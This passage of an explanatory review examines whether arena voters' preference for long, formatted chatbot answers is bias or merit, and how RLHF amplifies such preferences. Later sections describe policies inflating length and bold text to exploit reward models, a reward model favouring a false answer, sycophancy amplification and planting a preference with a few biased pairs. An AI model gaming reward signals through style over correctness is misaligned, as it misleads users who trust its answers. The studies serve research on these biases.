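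| Maths | +16.3% | +10.3% | +7.2% | +1.5% | +4.7% | 1,472 |
| Writing | +15.1%* | −6.1%* | +11.5%* | +9.6%* | +3.8% | 12,587 |
| List or table | +7.8% | +16.8%* | +13.1%* | +16.9%* | −3.3% | 2,956 |
| Translation | −11.8% | +23.2%* | +5.5% | +3.0% | +12.1% | 2,451 |

Seventeen of the 45 estimates have intervals that exclude zero, compared with about two expected by chance. These regressions include only the formatting features, so the estimates for bold and lists may still reflect response length.

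Translation is the only task with a negative estimate for bold text. This makes sense, because a translator who adds emphasis changes the text. But the interval includes zero, so bold text may make no difference to votes on translations, or may help a little.

Code blocks are associated with winning when people ask for code or a table and with losing when they ask for a piece of writing. The formatting regression hides these opposite preferences because its coefficient for code blocks, estimated over all battles, is close to zero. An arena that adjusts every battle by the same coefficient will correct too little for code blocks in requests for code or tables and fail to correct for the penalty against them in writing requests.

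### SEAL Showdown

Scale AI, which published the *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), sells evaluation and data services to AI developers, so it stands to gain if people trust its leaderboard. SEAL Showdown users chat with a model of their choice, and the application occasionally offers them a comparison with another model's answer. The first ranking covered 13 models.

Scale AI found that winning answers tended to be longer, use more Markdown and take longer to load. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the other answer won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. The remaining 13% were presumably ties, and without them the longer answer would have won roughly 77%. A 2,000-token difference is extreme, since the median answer on Compar:IA has 691 tokens in total. These raw win rates also include any advantage that the wordier models had for other reasons.

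Changes in the ranking show which models benefited from each feature. Controlling for length alone moved Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to tenth. Controlling for Markdown alone raised OpenAI's o3 from ninth to fifth. When Scale AI called o3 and the smaller o4-mini from its own application, both often returned text without consistent Markdown, which Scale AI displayed unchanged.

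The correlation between longer loading times and winning votes is surprising, since people generally dislike waiting. Scale AI suggests that people may take a delay as a sign of careful thought. Another possibility is that slower answers are more thoroughly worked out, so voters could be responding to the answer rather than the wait. Scale AI acknowledges that factors outside its regression might explain the correlation.

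Voters on Scale AI's Showdown also prefer long, formatted answers. Unlike anonymous visitors to a public site, they are verified and limited to one account each. Most have a college degree, their median age is 31, and people with fewer than 20 battles cast 95% of the votes. The strength of their preference is hard to compare with that in other arenas because Scale AI published neither its style coefficients nor the total number of battles.

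### Why length leads in one arena and bold in another

Chatbot Arena's 0.249 for length and Compar:IA's +8.3% come from different formulas, and Zilinskas and colleagues warn that their coefficients are not numerically comparable with Chatbot Arena's. The two figures therefore don't show that English speakers like length and the French like bold text.

Chatbot Arena measures the difference in length as a ratio, so 200 extra tokens count for much more between two short answers than between two long ones. Compar:IA's researchers standardised the raw difference, so 200 extra tokens count the same however long the answers are.

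Voters seem to respond more to the ratio of the two answers' lengths than to the raw difference. When Zilinskas and colleagues split the Compar:IA battles by answer length, a standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among the shorter answers and 6.3% higher odds among the longer ones. A single coefficient for raw length averages over both groups.

For bold text, the formulas' strengths are reversed. When one answer has no bold text, Chatbot Arena's ratio is the same however much the other has, whereas the raw difference increases with the amount. Each arena's formula probably suits the feature that ranks highest there.

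The length coefficient also depends on which other features are in the regression. Zilinskas and colleagues came closest to Chatbot Arena's regression when they added length to the formatting features but left out the language measures. In that version, length had the largest coefficient on Compar:IA too. It shrank when they added the language measures, one of which was the simple ratio of different words to total words. That ratio falls automatically as answers get longer, so it absorbs part of the association that would otherwise go to length. The two arenas therefore disagree less than their headline figures suggest.

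The answers also differed, because LMSYS's coefficients describe the models people compared in 2024, while the Compar:IA release runs to July 2026 and includes much newer ones. A standard deviation depends on how much the models in an arena differ, so one standard deviation of bold text may mean a few extra phrases in one arena and a dozen in another. Even with the same formula and four features, Huang and colleagues estimated a length coefficient of 0.169 in one stage of their small arena and 0.394 in another, with wide intervals around both.

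The comparisons that do make sense are within a single regression, or between the signs of the estimates in different arenas.

### Which popular claims hold up

Surge AI, a company that sells training data, has argued that the easiest ways to climb Chatbot Arena's ranking are to write longer answers and use bold headers, bullet points and emoji. It has repeated the argument while promoting its own rival arena. The programmer Simon Willison made the milder claim that bulleted lists and answers of a very specific length tend to do better.

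The evidence is strongest for length. Longer answers tend to win on Chatbot Arena, in its search tab, on Compar:IA and on SEAL Showdown, and the first three results account for differences in strength between the models. The advantage is smaller for factual questions and for answers that are already long.

It is unclear whether there is an ideal length, as Willison suggests, because none of these regressions allows the effect of length to change direction. On Compar:IA, the estimated effect of length was still positive in the longer half of the battles, so if voters begin to prefer shorter answers at some point, that point is probably well beyond the typical answer's length.

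Formatting in general is also associated with winning, but the evidence for bullet points is weak. With length held equal, using one standard deviation more lists was associated with about 3% higher odds of winning on Chatbot Arena in 2024. On Compar:IA the increase was 1.7%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Lists may still help as part of a well-organised answer, because a regression can't cleanly separate features that nearly always occur together. The evidence for bold text is much stronger on Compar:IA than on Chatbot Arena.

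Emoji do not win votes everywhere. Their coefficient on Chatbot Arena was slightly negative, and Findeis and colleagues measured a strength of 0.00. The two answers differed in emoji in only about 200 of the 10,000 battles in their sample (2%), so emoji could hardly have decided many votes in 2024. Compar:IA is the exception. Emoji there were associated with 3.3% higher odds of winning overall and 11.5% higher odds in writing tasks. Its researchers had no measure of tone, so some of this association may reflect a preference for friendly answers, which probably contain more emoji.

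## Are these preferences a bias or a sign of better answers?

Voters may choose long, formatted answers because they look authoritative, whatever they contain, or because the extra detail is useful and the headers and bold text make it easier to find. Style control removes an error from the ranking if looks sway voters, but it lowers the scores of models that deserved them if the detail and structure help people.

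A single answer's formatting could both bias voters and make the answer more useful. An answer that lists seven steps for getting wine out of a carpet might include three that are padding, but its bold warning about hot water may save the carpet. LMSYS never treated style as purely a bias. In its post on style control, it said that style's effect on votes makes sense because people care about presentation as well as content.

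### Why votes alone can't decide

Length can go with winning for at least four reasons, and the same is true of formatting:

- Length → vote. Voters take length as a sign of effort and pick the longer answer without reading it closely.
- Length → quality → vote. The extra text contains a step or a warning that the reader needs, so the longer answer is better.
- Quality → length, and quality → vote. The answer is long because it is right, as when a model writes out its working, and voters reward it for being right.
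- Skill → length, and skill → quality → vote. Better models happen to write more, and the length itself does nothing.

Giving each model its own strength score in the regression accounts for much, but not all, of the last possibility, because a model can be unusually good at some prompts and also write more on those prompts. The score doesn't help separate the other three possibilities.

Suppose two models are equally strong and the longer answer wins 56 of 100 battles, about what Chatbot Arena's 2024 length coefficient implies for a difference of one standard deviation. Either bias or better answers could produce this result. If 88 voters judged the answers on their merits and split evenly, while the other 12 skimmed and picked the longer one, the longer answer would win 44 + 12 = 56 battles. It would also win 56 if everyone read carefully, with votes splitting evenly in 88 battles where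 the answers were equally good and going to the longer answer in 12 where it had a step the shorter one lacked.

The length coefficient is the same in both cases. Removing the effect of length corrects a mistake if 12 voters skimmed, but it discards 12 deserved wins if the shorter answers were incomplete. A million more votes would only make the 56% estimate more precise. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need evidence besides votes, such as a check of which answers were correct or a deliberate change in presentation.

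### Longer conversations

People who have exchanged several messages with two chatbots know more about them than people who have read one answer from each. If formatting mainly serves as a first impression, it should matter less to the first group.

Zilinskas and colleagues found this pattern for bold text on Compar:IA, where 88.7% of the votes came after a single message from the user. The table shows how much the odds of winning changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each feature.

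| Feature | One user message | Two or more | Is the difference significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +30.1% | +7.4% | Yes |
| Headers | +11.1% | +6.8% | Yes |
| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% | No |
| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% | Yes |
| Emoji | +2.4% | +6.0% | Yes |

For bold text, this is a drop in win rate between equal models from 57% to 52%. When the regression also included length and language, the estimate for bold fell from 15.8% to 3.1%. The estimates for length (10.9% and 7.7%) and vocabulary variety (16.2% and 13.7%) did not fall significantly. Allowing the effect of formatting to vary by topic made almost no difference.

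However, users decide whether to continue. Those who do may have harder questions, may be trying to get a better answer after two poor ones, or may never have cared much about bold text.

Part of the drop may also come from how Zilinskas and colleagues count features. They include all the bold text visible at the time of the vote, so longer conversations tend to produce larger differences. If voters respond to proportions, each extra bold phrase will then seem to matter less. But the same should be true of length, whose effect fell by much less, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

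Even if the drop is real, it fits both explanations. A superficial attraction would fade as voters learned more about the models. But bold text that helps a reader find the answer could also lose some of its value once the reader knows the material.

### Do adjusted rankings agree better with benchmarks?

If the preference for formatting is a bias, a ranking that adjusts for it should agree better with tests that have right answers. Compar:IA's public leaderboard uses style control by default, and the adjustment makes some models' positions more believable. On 27 July 2026, it moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to 1st and Mistral Medium 2508 from 2nd to 28th.

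Zilinskas and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because the belief that GPT-5.3 should lead comes from outside the data. The adjustment also made some models' rankings less believable. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 15th to 27th, while the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash fell only from 5th to 12th. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 154.9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 140.3.

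Zilinskas and colleagues then compared whole rankings, using their research data instead of the live board. The table gives the rank correlation between each benchmark and the Compar:IA ranking, before and after adjustment for formatting. A correlation of 1 means both rankings put the models in the same order.

| Benchmark | Main subject | Models | Raw | Adjusted | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
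| Epoch Capabilities Index | General | 38 | 0.717 | 0.703 | −0.079 to +0.054 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science | 32 | 0.753 | 0.741 | −0.063 to +0.035 |
| LiveBench | Mixed tasks | 17 | 0.419 | 0.277 | −0.485 to +0.097 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 13 | 0.699 | 0.655 | −0.223 to 0.000 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 12 | 0.413 | 0.399 | −0.149 to +0.073 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 10 | 0.537 | 0.488 | −0.367 to +0.209 |
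| Aider Polyglot | Programming | 10 | 0.382 | 0.345 | −0.314 to +0.199 |

The adjusted ranking agrees slightly less with all seven benchmarks. These drops are weaker evidence of a pattern than seven independent tests would be, because many of the same models appear in several rows. Every interval also includes zero, although the one for FrontierMath only just does. Adjusting for length and language as well lowered the correlation further on every benchmark except LiveBench and Aider Polyglot.

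Removing formatting didn't improve the agreement anywhere, though it should have somewhere if formatting were a large and pure bias. This is weak evidence that formatting correlates with ability. However, the Epoch comparison doesn't include GPT-5.3 or Mistral Medium 2508, so it doesn't test the biggest moves on the live board.

These benchmarks also measure something different from what most Compar:IA users want. Many of the French prompts ask for explanations, and a model can be excellent at research mathematics but bad at explaining a tax form. Adjusting for formatting raised the correlation with all four versions of Chatbot Arena's ranking that Zilinskas and colleagues tried, but none of the gains was statistically reliable. The largest gain was with the style-controlled French ranking, which makes sense because both adjustments remove similar things.

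### Answers with deliberate mistakes

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) decided in advance which answers would be wrong. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions. Some were correct, while others had factual errors or the spelling and grammar mistakes of someone learning English. Each kind was written in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50, and they corrected the texts by hand when GPT-4 hadn't followed instructions. For a question about dealing with stress, the version with major errors recommends ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

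Then 377 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, compared the answers in pairs. They had to wait 20 seconds before submitting a choice. Twenty people with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country judged a sample of 200 pairs. Wu and Aji turned the choices into Elo ratings, starting from 1,000.

| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1,091 | 1,162 |
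| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1,029 |
| Major factual errors, about 100 words | 1,025 | 892 |
| Major factual errors, about 50 words | 937 | 832 |
| Grammar mistakes, about 100 words | 1,015 | 1,108 |

The crowd rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, which means the long answers would be expected to win about 58% of the time. The experts rated the short correct answers higher, and by their ratings those answers would be expected to win about 69% of the time.

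The two groups disagreed mainly about errors. Adding major errors to the long correct answer lowered its score by 66 points with the crowd and 270 with the experts. Halving its length lowered the score by 121 points with the crowd and 133 with the experts. Across all six kinds of answer, the short version scored 93 points lower on average with the crowd and 154 lower with the experts. So the experts, who were better at catching mistakes, still wanted detail, as one would expect if detail has some value.

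Wu and Aji call the experts the judges least biased towards long answers, because the experts chose the longer answer least often. The experts also declared more ties, which may explain why the two measures differ. The experts' ratings are rough, since some versions appeared in as few as 28 of the 200 comparisons.

In another part of the experiment, people rated accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The crowd rated correct 50-word answers 93 points lower for accuracy than correct 100-word answers, and the experts rated them 140 points lower. The shorter answers had no more errors, so length does seem to have misled both groups here.

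Unlike Wu and Aji's crowd, Arena voters ask their own questions, which could make them better or worse at noticing mistakes. They may know the subject, and they can sometimes test an answer by running the code. But someone who asks because they don't know the answer is less able to notice a mistake. The experiment also didn't vary Markdown, so it provides no evidence about bold text or lists.

### What extra text does to trust

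An experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of a language model's explanations and how certain they sounded. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra text didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This effect is close to a pure bias, although the experiment measured confidence, not choices between two answers.

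Adding an explanation to an answer has a similar effect. In an experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer with an explanation, only 17.2% of participants' own answers were correct, lower than without an explanation. Explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question.

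A third experiment was more favourable to length. In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), people judged whether a question-answering system was right. Those who read the explanations on a screen did better with longer ones than with concise ones, while those who listened did worse with the longer ones. Extra text can therefore be useful if people can skim it and go back, as they can with answers in an arena. Headers and bold text presumably make this easier.

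### Experiments on presentation alone

A site could easily test the effect of Markdown alone by removing the asterisks and hash signs from a copy of an answer and showing voters both versions in random order. Nobody seems to have published such a trial, though Li and colleagues hoped for one in 2024 and Zilinskas and colleagues were still recommending one two years later. They predict that if bold text and headers work by guiding a reader's attention, adding them at random should change more votes in single-turn battles than in longer conversations. Researchers have tested reward models with such pairs, but those tests show what the models learned, not what people want.

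Such a trial would show whether formatting causes people to vote for an answer, which the existing data can't. But people might choose the formatted version because it is easier to use, so to tell whether the preference is a bias, the researchers would also have to measure how well people understood the answer or whether it solved their problem.

Education researchers have tested whether formatting helps people understand a text. Zilinskas and colleagues cite a 2018 meta-analysis of 103 studies, with 12,201 participants, on headings, emphasis and other cues in learning materials. On average, the cues helped people remember and apply the material, and people reported less mental effort. So formatting can make a text better. But the author of a lesson knows which points matter, and a chatbot may bold the wrong phrases.

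*Mind the Style* (Derner, Kučera and colleagues, 2026) tested how a chatbot's tone affects both user satisfaction and task success. Participants tried to find an embassy on a map with the chatbot's help. The researchers randomly assigned 155 people to a warm, encouraging version and 157 to a brief, task-focused one. Both versions gave the same route.

People who used the friendly chatbot were more satisfied with the conversation than those who used the direct one, with an average score of 101.9 against 95.9 on a scale from 19 to 133. They also did better at the task, with 76% choosing the right building compared with 62%. The two groups didn't differ significantly in how natural or helpful they found the chatbot, or in how many would have preferred to ask a human.

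Tone may not explain the whole difference, because the friendly version also wrote more, repeated instructions when people seemed confused and sometimes mentioned nearby landmarks. Another 158 people got plain step-by-step instructions and no chatbot, and they had the highest success rate.

Satisfaction was also a poor guide to success in the experiment. After the regression accounted for tone and other factors, people who found the embassy were not significantly more satisfied than those who didn't. Frequent chatbot users were more satisfied but less likely to find the embassy. Each participant saw only one version, so Derner and colleagues' results don't show which version people would have voted for.

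### When voters have to explain themselves

If voters prefer longer answers because they read carelessly, asking them for reasons should weaken that preference. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used paid, trained annotators to compare how well models played characters in social situations, such as a meeting between two former colleagues whose careers have gone in different directions.

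At least three people judged each pair of responses. They had to support every judgement with specific points from the text, not vague praise such as "more thorough". Under these conditions, the winning response was longer in only 51% of comparisons.

Wang and colleagues take this as confirmation that their design controls length bias. The result is encouraging, but the study differed from a public arena in several ways that could also explain it. The models were told to keep each reply to one to three sentences, so one could hardly offer much more detail than another. The task had no use for headers or lists. Extra length rarely adds information in a role-play, so even careless voters might not have favoured longer replies. To find out what the written reasons contributed, Wang and colleagues would have needed a second group of annotators who voted on the same responses without giving reasons.

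### How much do voters differ?

Whether a style is an improvement may also depend on the reader, and an average coefficient hides such differences.

Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026), in *Personalized Benchmarking*, used Chatbot Arena's first public data release, from 2023, to rank models separately for each of 115 users who had voted in at least 25 battles. With Bradley-Terry scores, the correlation between a user's own ranking and the overall ranking averaged 0.04, and it was below 0.1 for 57% of users. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that overall rankings fail to describe what most individuals prefer.

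The data don't really support such a strong conclusion. With 25 votes spread over 20 models, each model appears in two or three battles on average. A ranking from so few battles would be mostly noise, so the correlation would be near zero even if all users had identical tastes. When Gârbacea and colleagues calculated Elo ratings from the same votes, the average correlation rose to 0.43. If differences in taste were the main cause of the low correlation, changing the formula shouldn't change the correlation so much.

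They also found that the topics and writing style of a person's prompts helped predict that person's ranking. Using these features reduced the prediction error by 35% for Elo ratings and 12% for Bradley-Terry scores, compared with giving everyone the average ranking. But the test group had only 18 users, and the analysis looked at how people write their own prompts, so it doesn't show which people prefer bold text in answers.

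Other studies provide better evidence of disagreement because several people judged the same texts. In *Social Arena*, all three annotators gave the same verdict in 39% of cases, two of three agreed in 53%, and all three differed in 8%. With four possible verdicts, random guessing would have produced full agreement in only 6%. So the annotators shared a standard but still disagreed in most cases, despite their training. Wu and Aji's crowd and experts agreed barely more than chance would predict, with a kappa of 0.08 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

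People also disagree about style when the content is roughly the same. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had rewritten to improve them. On average they found the rewritten versions clearer and more exciting, but they preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases. Readers differed noticeably, and some clearly favoured the originals.

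Nobody has yet measured how much formatting preferences differ among arena voters. The Compar:IA release has no user identifiers, so researchers can't tell whether some voters consistently pick the answer with more bold text while others avoid it.

### Surge AI's case against Chatbot Arena

Surge AI makes the bluntest case for bias. It says Chatbot Arena's voters skim for two seconds, don't check facts and choose whatever looks impressive. Its staff reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them.

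Surge describes two of these votes. In one, the winning answer placed a line from *The Wizard of Oz* in the wrong scene, and the losing answer had it right. According to the winning answer in the other, a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The round pan's area is about 64 square inches, a little over half the rectangular pan's 117.

The examples show that voters sometimes reward false answers, as one would expect from Wu and Aji's experiment. The 52% disagreement rate is much harder to interpret. Surge doesn't say how it selected the votes, who reviewed them, or whether the reviewers knew which answer had won. If every vote had a winner and the reviewers always picked one too, random votes would have differed from the reviewers' choices about 50% of the time, so the voters would have done no better than chance. If the review included ties, some of the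 disagreements may be minor.

Arena votes are not random overall, since random votes could not have given GPT-4-turbo its 90% win rate against Mistral-7b-instruct. Voters could still consistently choose the worse answer when two answers are close in quality but look very different. Surge gives no data for its claim that voters spend two seconds reading. Haste may not be the main problem anyway, because Wu and Aji's crowd workers had to wait 20 seconds and still gave little weight to major errors.

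Surge has a commercial interest in the argument, since it would like developers to pay for the alternative, careful human evaluation. According to Sacra's *Neutrality Built Into Arena's Model*, an investor research page, public benchmarks help companies such as Surge sell data and evaluation products. Arena has an interest too, since the leaderboard is its main asset.

Arena doesn't appear to have replied to Surge directly. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which answers a different criticism, describes Arena's mission as truthful and scientific evaluation based on real-world use. Arena conceded that its study of tone is observational and that answers with a positive tone may also be better.

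The two companies partly disagree about what a leaderboard is for. A vote for a pleasant but false answer is a valid measurement if the leaderboard should show what people like, but an error if it should show which model to rely on. Voters may be unable to notice that error before they vote. For example, someone wrongly told that the batter for a 9-by-13-inch cake fits in a 9-inch round pan would find out only when it overflowed, well after voting.

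## How does a small preference for formatting grow during training?

Training pushes a policy towards the answers that score best rather than matching the proportions in which people voted. If voters pick the formatted version of an answer 55% of the time, a policy trained on that preference can end up formatting three quarters of its answers, or nearly all of them.

The reward model may exaggerate the labels' preference for formatting, and the policy may then exaggerate the reward model's preference. Researchers have seen both happen in open models, though mostly with labels from sources other than arena votes.

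### From a 55% preference to 76% of answers

In RLHF, the penalty for straying from the starting model is usually the KL divergence (short for Kullback-Leibler), which measures how far the new policy's probabilities have moved from the old ones. The policy tries to maximise:

average reward − β × KL divergence

The number β is the price of moving. There is an exact formula for the best policy at a given price, which Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, use as their starting point:

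new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

At the optimum, reward − β × ln(new probability / old probability) must be the same for every answer to a prompt. If it were higher for one answer, making that answer slightly more likely and the others slightly less likely would improve the training objective. Solving for the new probability gives the formula.

Suppose the starting model formats 30% of its answers to a prompt, and a formatted answer earns 0.2 more reward than an equally good plain one. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the formatted answer then wins 55% of the time. One standard deviation more bold text had about the same effect on Compar:IA. With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of formatting by exp(0.2 / 0.1), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 0.43 to 3.17, which raises the share of formatted answers from 30% to 76%.

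The reward model in this example matches the voters' preferences exactly, so all of the growth comes from optimisation. The amount of growth depends on β. The share would reach only 34% with β at 1, but 96% with β at 0.05.

Lamparth and colleagues point out that doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two reward models can therefore rank every pair of answers the same way and still produce different policies, because one model's scores are more spread out.

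The same growth can happen in small steps. Suppose a policy writes two answers to each prompt, a judge with the 55% preference picks one, and the policy learns to match the picks. In the first round, the share of formatted answers rises from 30% to 32%, which would be easy to miss. If the policy repeats this with new pairs each round, the share reaches 54% after ten rounds and 76% after twenty.

### Where the example is too simple

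The formula applies to each prompt separately, so formatting can grow only on prompts where the starting model formats some of its answers but not all. If the model always used lists for 30% of prompts and never for the others, the share of answers with lists would stay at 30%, because an answer that starts with zero probability keeps zero probability whatever its reward.

The reward for formatting also varies between answers. Suppose formatting improves half of the answers that use it, raising their reward 0.5 above that of a plain answer, and spoils the other half, lowering their reward by 0.5. Its average effect on reward is zero, and formatted answers win half of their comparisons with plain ones. But with β at 0.1, the formula multiplies the weight of the improved answers by about 148 and that of the spoiled ones by less than 0.01, so formatted answers still grow from 30% to 97% of the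 output.

Nearly all of that 97% would be the helpful kind, so the growth would be an improvement if the reward model is right about which answers formatting helps. The growth also means that a style with an average win rate of 50% may not stay at its current level. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses a condition of this kind to predict when training increases flattering agreement with the user. The condition compares the average exponentiated reward for each type of answer, which depends heavily on the highest-scoring answers of that type.

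Real training usually stops before it reaches the optimum, and a β value from one system is hard to apply to another because reward models use different scales. The formula helps explain why small preferences grow, but researchers have to train models to find out how much they grow in practice.

### Length came first

The early evidence was about length. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains people's choices between long answers to open questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains conversations for which a model was instructed to write better and worse replies. For each dataset, they trained a reward model, then optimised a policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

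| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that prefer the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

WebGPT's results are close to the worked example. People chose the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, but the policy's answers more than doubled in length.

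For the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers by length into 20-token bins and compared rewards before and after PPO within each bin. On WebGPT the reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 among answers of similar length. This estimate is rough because few answers from before and after training were similar in length. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept answers shorter, 15% of the gain was not due to length.

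That stronger penalty also partly tests the theory. On WebGPT, it kept the average answer to 120 tokens instead of 230, as the formula would suggest, but on the other two datasets it barely changed length.

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a reward based only on how close an answer came to a target length. OpenAI models acting as annotators preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, 59% on Stack and 64% on RLCD. With the learned reward models, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%. The annotators' preference for length may explain part of this result, but it can't explain all of it. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave longer text than the length reward on WebGPT and RLCD, yet those answers were preferred only 48% and 52% of the time. Training for length seems to have also made the answers more descriptive.

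Length is easier to learn than accuracy, so a reward model with limited data can end up relying on length far more than the labels justify. This can turn a 55.7% preference for longer answers into a correlation of 0.72 between length and reward. Singhal and colleagues tracked reward models' confidence on each training pair and found that it stayed near zero for most pairs. The models were confident mainly when one answer was clearly longer, and most of their confident mistakes were on pairs where people had chosen the shorter answer.

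When the WebGPT labels were balanced so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, the correlation between length and reward disappeared. The reward model's accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to guessing, so the model had apparently learned little besides a preference for longer answers.

### Formatting in the labels

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) extended this work from length to formatting, and later studies of the subject build on their experiment. The researchers first counted how often preferred and rejected answers contained each formatting element. Their data included about 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena's 55K release and two collections labelled by GPT-4. One comes from the AlpacaEval benchmark, and the other is UltraFeedback, a public training set with ratings for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and how well answers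 followed instructions.

The table gives the percentage of preferred answers with each element, followed by the percentage of rejected ones.

| Element | Chatbot Arena (people) | AlpacaEval (GPT-4) | UltraFeedback (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 7.6 / 4.5 | 32.1 / 9.3 | 3.3 / 2.0 |
| Lists | 38.8 / 31.7 | 57.2 / 43.0 | 34.2 / 23.3 |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5 / 15.8 | 21.9 / 18.8 | 23.4 / 24.0 |

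Preferred answers on Chatbot Arena were also longer, at 192 words against 160.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-4 both like bold text and lists, and that GPT-4's preference is typically stronger. The counts alone only weakly support the claim that GPT-4's preference is stronger, because they don't control for which model wrote each answer. AlpacaEval compares hundreds of models of very different strength with a GPT-4 baseline. If strong models use more bold text, it will be much more common in winning answers even if the judge doesn't favor it. In UltraFeedback, bold was about 1.6 times as common in preferred answers as in rejected ones, a ratio no higher than in the Chatbot Arena votes.

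### Pairs that differ only in format

A better test holds the content fixed. Zhang and colleagues took prompts from Chatbot Arena, had seven open models answer them, and prepared 200 pairs for each element, with one version containing the element and one without it. They gave the pairs to an LLM judge, GPT-4 Turbo, and to several open preference models. The table shows how often each model chose the version with the element, with ties counted as half.

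| Model | Bold | Lists | Emoji | Exclamation marks | Links |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 87.3% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 84.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 64.5% |
| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 27.0% |

For bold text, GPT-4 Turbo chose the formatted version in 80% of pairs, rated 19% as ties and chose the plain version in 1%.

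All five models favour bold but agree on little else. FsfairX nearly always rejects emoji, while Skywork-Critic nearly always picks them. A policy's eventual style could therefore depend a good deal on which reward model its developer used. ArmoRM scores several qualities of an answer separately, which may be why it shows no preference on lists, but it still chose bold 98% of the time.

Formatting can also overturn a judgement about content. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two correct solutions to a problem about a building's shadow and chose the more rigorous one. When the researchers put parts of the other solution in bold, GPT-4 chose that one instead.

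When two answers have identical content, even a tiny formatting bonus decides which one wins, so a high win rate doesn't show how strong the reward model's preference is. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026) give an example in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* in which two answers explain why leaves change colour. One is long, partly in bold, and credits a made-up "autumn hormone", while the other is short, plain and correct. The reward model FsfairX scored the false answer slightly higher, at −3.0312 compared with −3.0468 for the correct one.

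In the KL formula, with β at 0.1 and a 30% starting share, a gap of 0.0156 would raise the share of formatted answers to only about 33%. But if a developer uses the scores to label pairs for DPO, the size of the gap is ignored, and the model is trained to favor the answer with the invented hormone because it scored higher.

No people judged Zhang and colleagues' pairs, so voters might not agree with the models.

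### Planting a preference in a reward model

Zhang and colleagues next tested how much biased data it takes to change a reward model. They removed every UltraFeedback pair in which either answer contained one of the elements, leaving 71,600 pairs. Then they added a small number of pairs in which the formatted answer always won, trained a reward model on the mixture and ran it on the 200 test pairs.

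| Biased pairs added | Chose bold | Chose lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

The bold and list figures come from separate runs, each with only that kind of pair added. Adding about 100 pairs, the smallest amount, moved lists from an even split to 71.5%. Adding about 500 moved bold to 88%. With only 200 test pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of up to seven points, so chance could explain the two smaller changes for bold but not the jump to 88%.

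The reward model slightly favored bold text even when it was trained on no formatted pairs. It was initialized from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already used a lot of bold text, and may have inherited the preference. If so, cleaning the preference data isn't enough to produce a neutral reward model.

Less than 1% of the data was enough to have this effect, but the setting was unusually favourable. All of the planted pairs showed the same preference, and Zhang and colleagues had removed every pair that might have shown the opposite one. In real votes, bold answers win only modestly more often than they lose. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn a formatting preference from very few consistent examples, but not how strong a preference it would learn from such mixed votes.

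### From the reward model to the policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy itself doesn't change. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a reward model trained on both kinds of planted pairs. As n grew, the share of answers with bold text rose from 42.8% to 51.9%, and the share with lists from 57.1% to 64.4%. Both shares also rose with the reward model trained without planted pairs, though generally by less.

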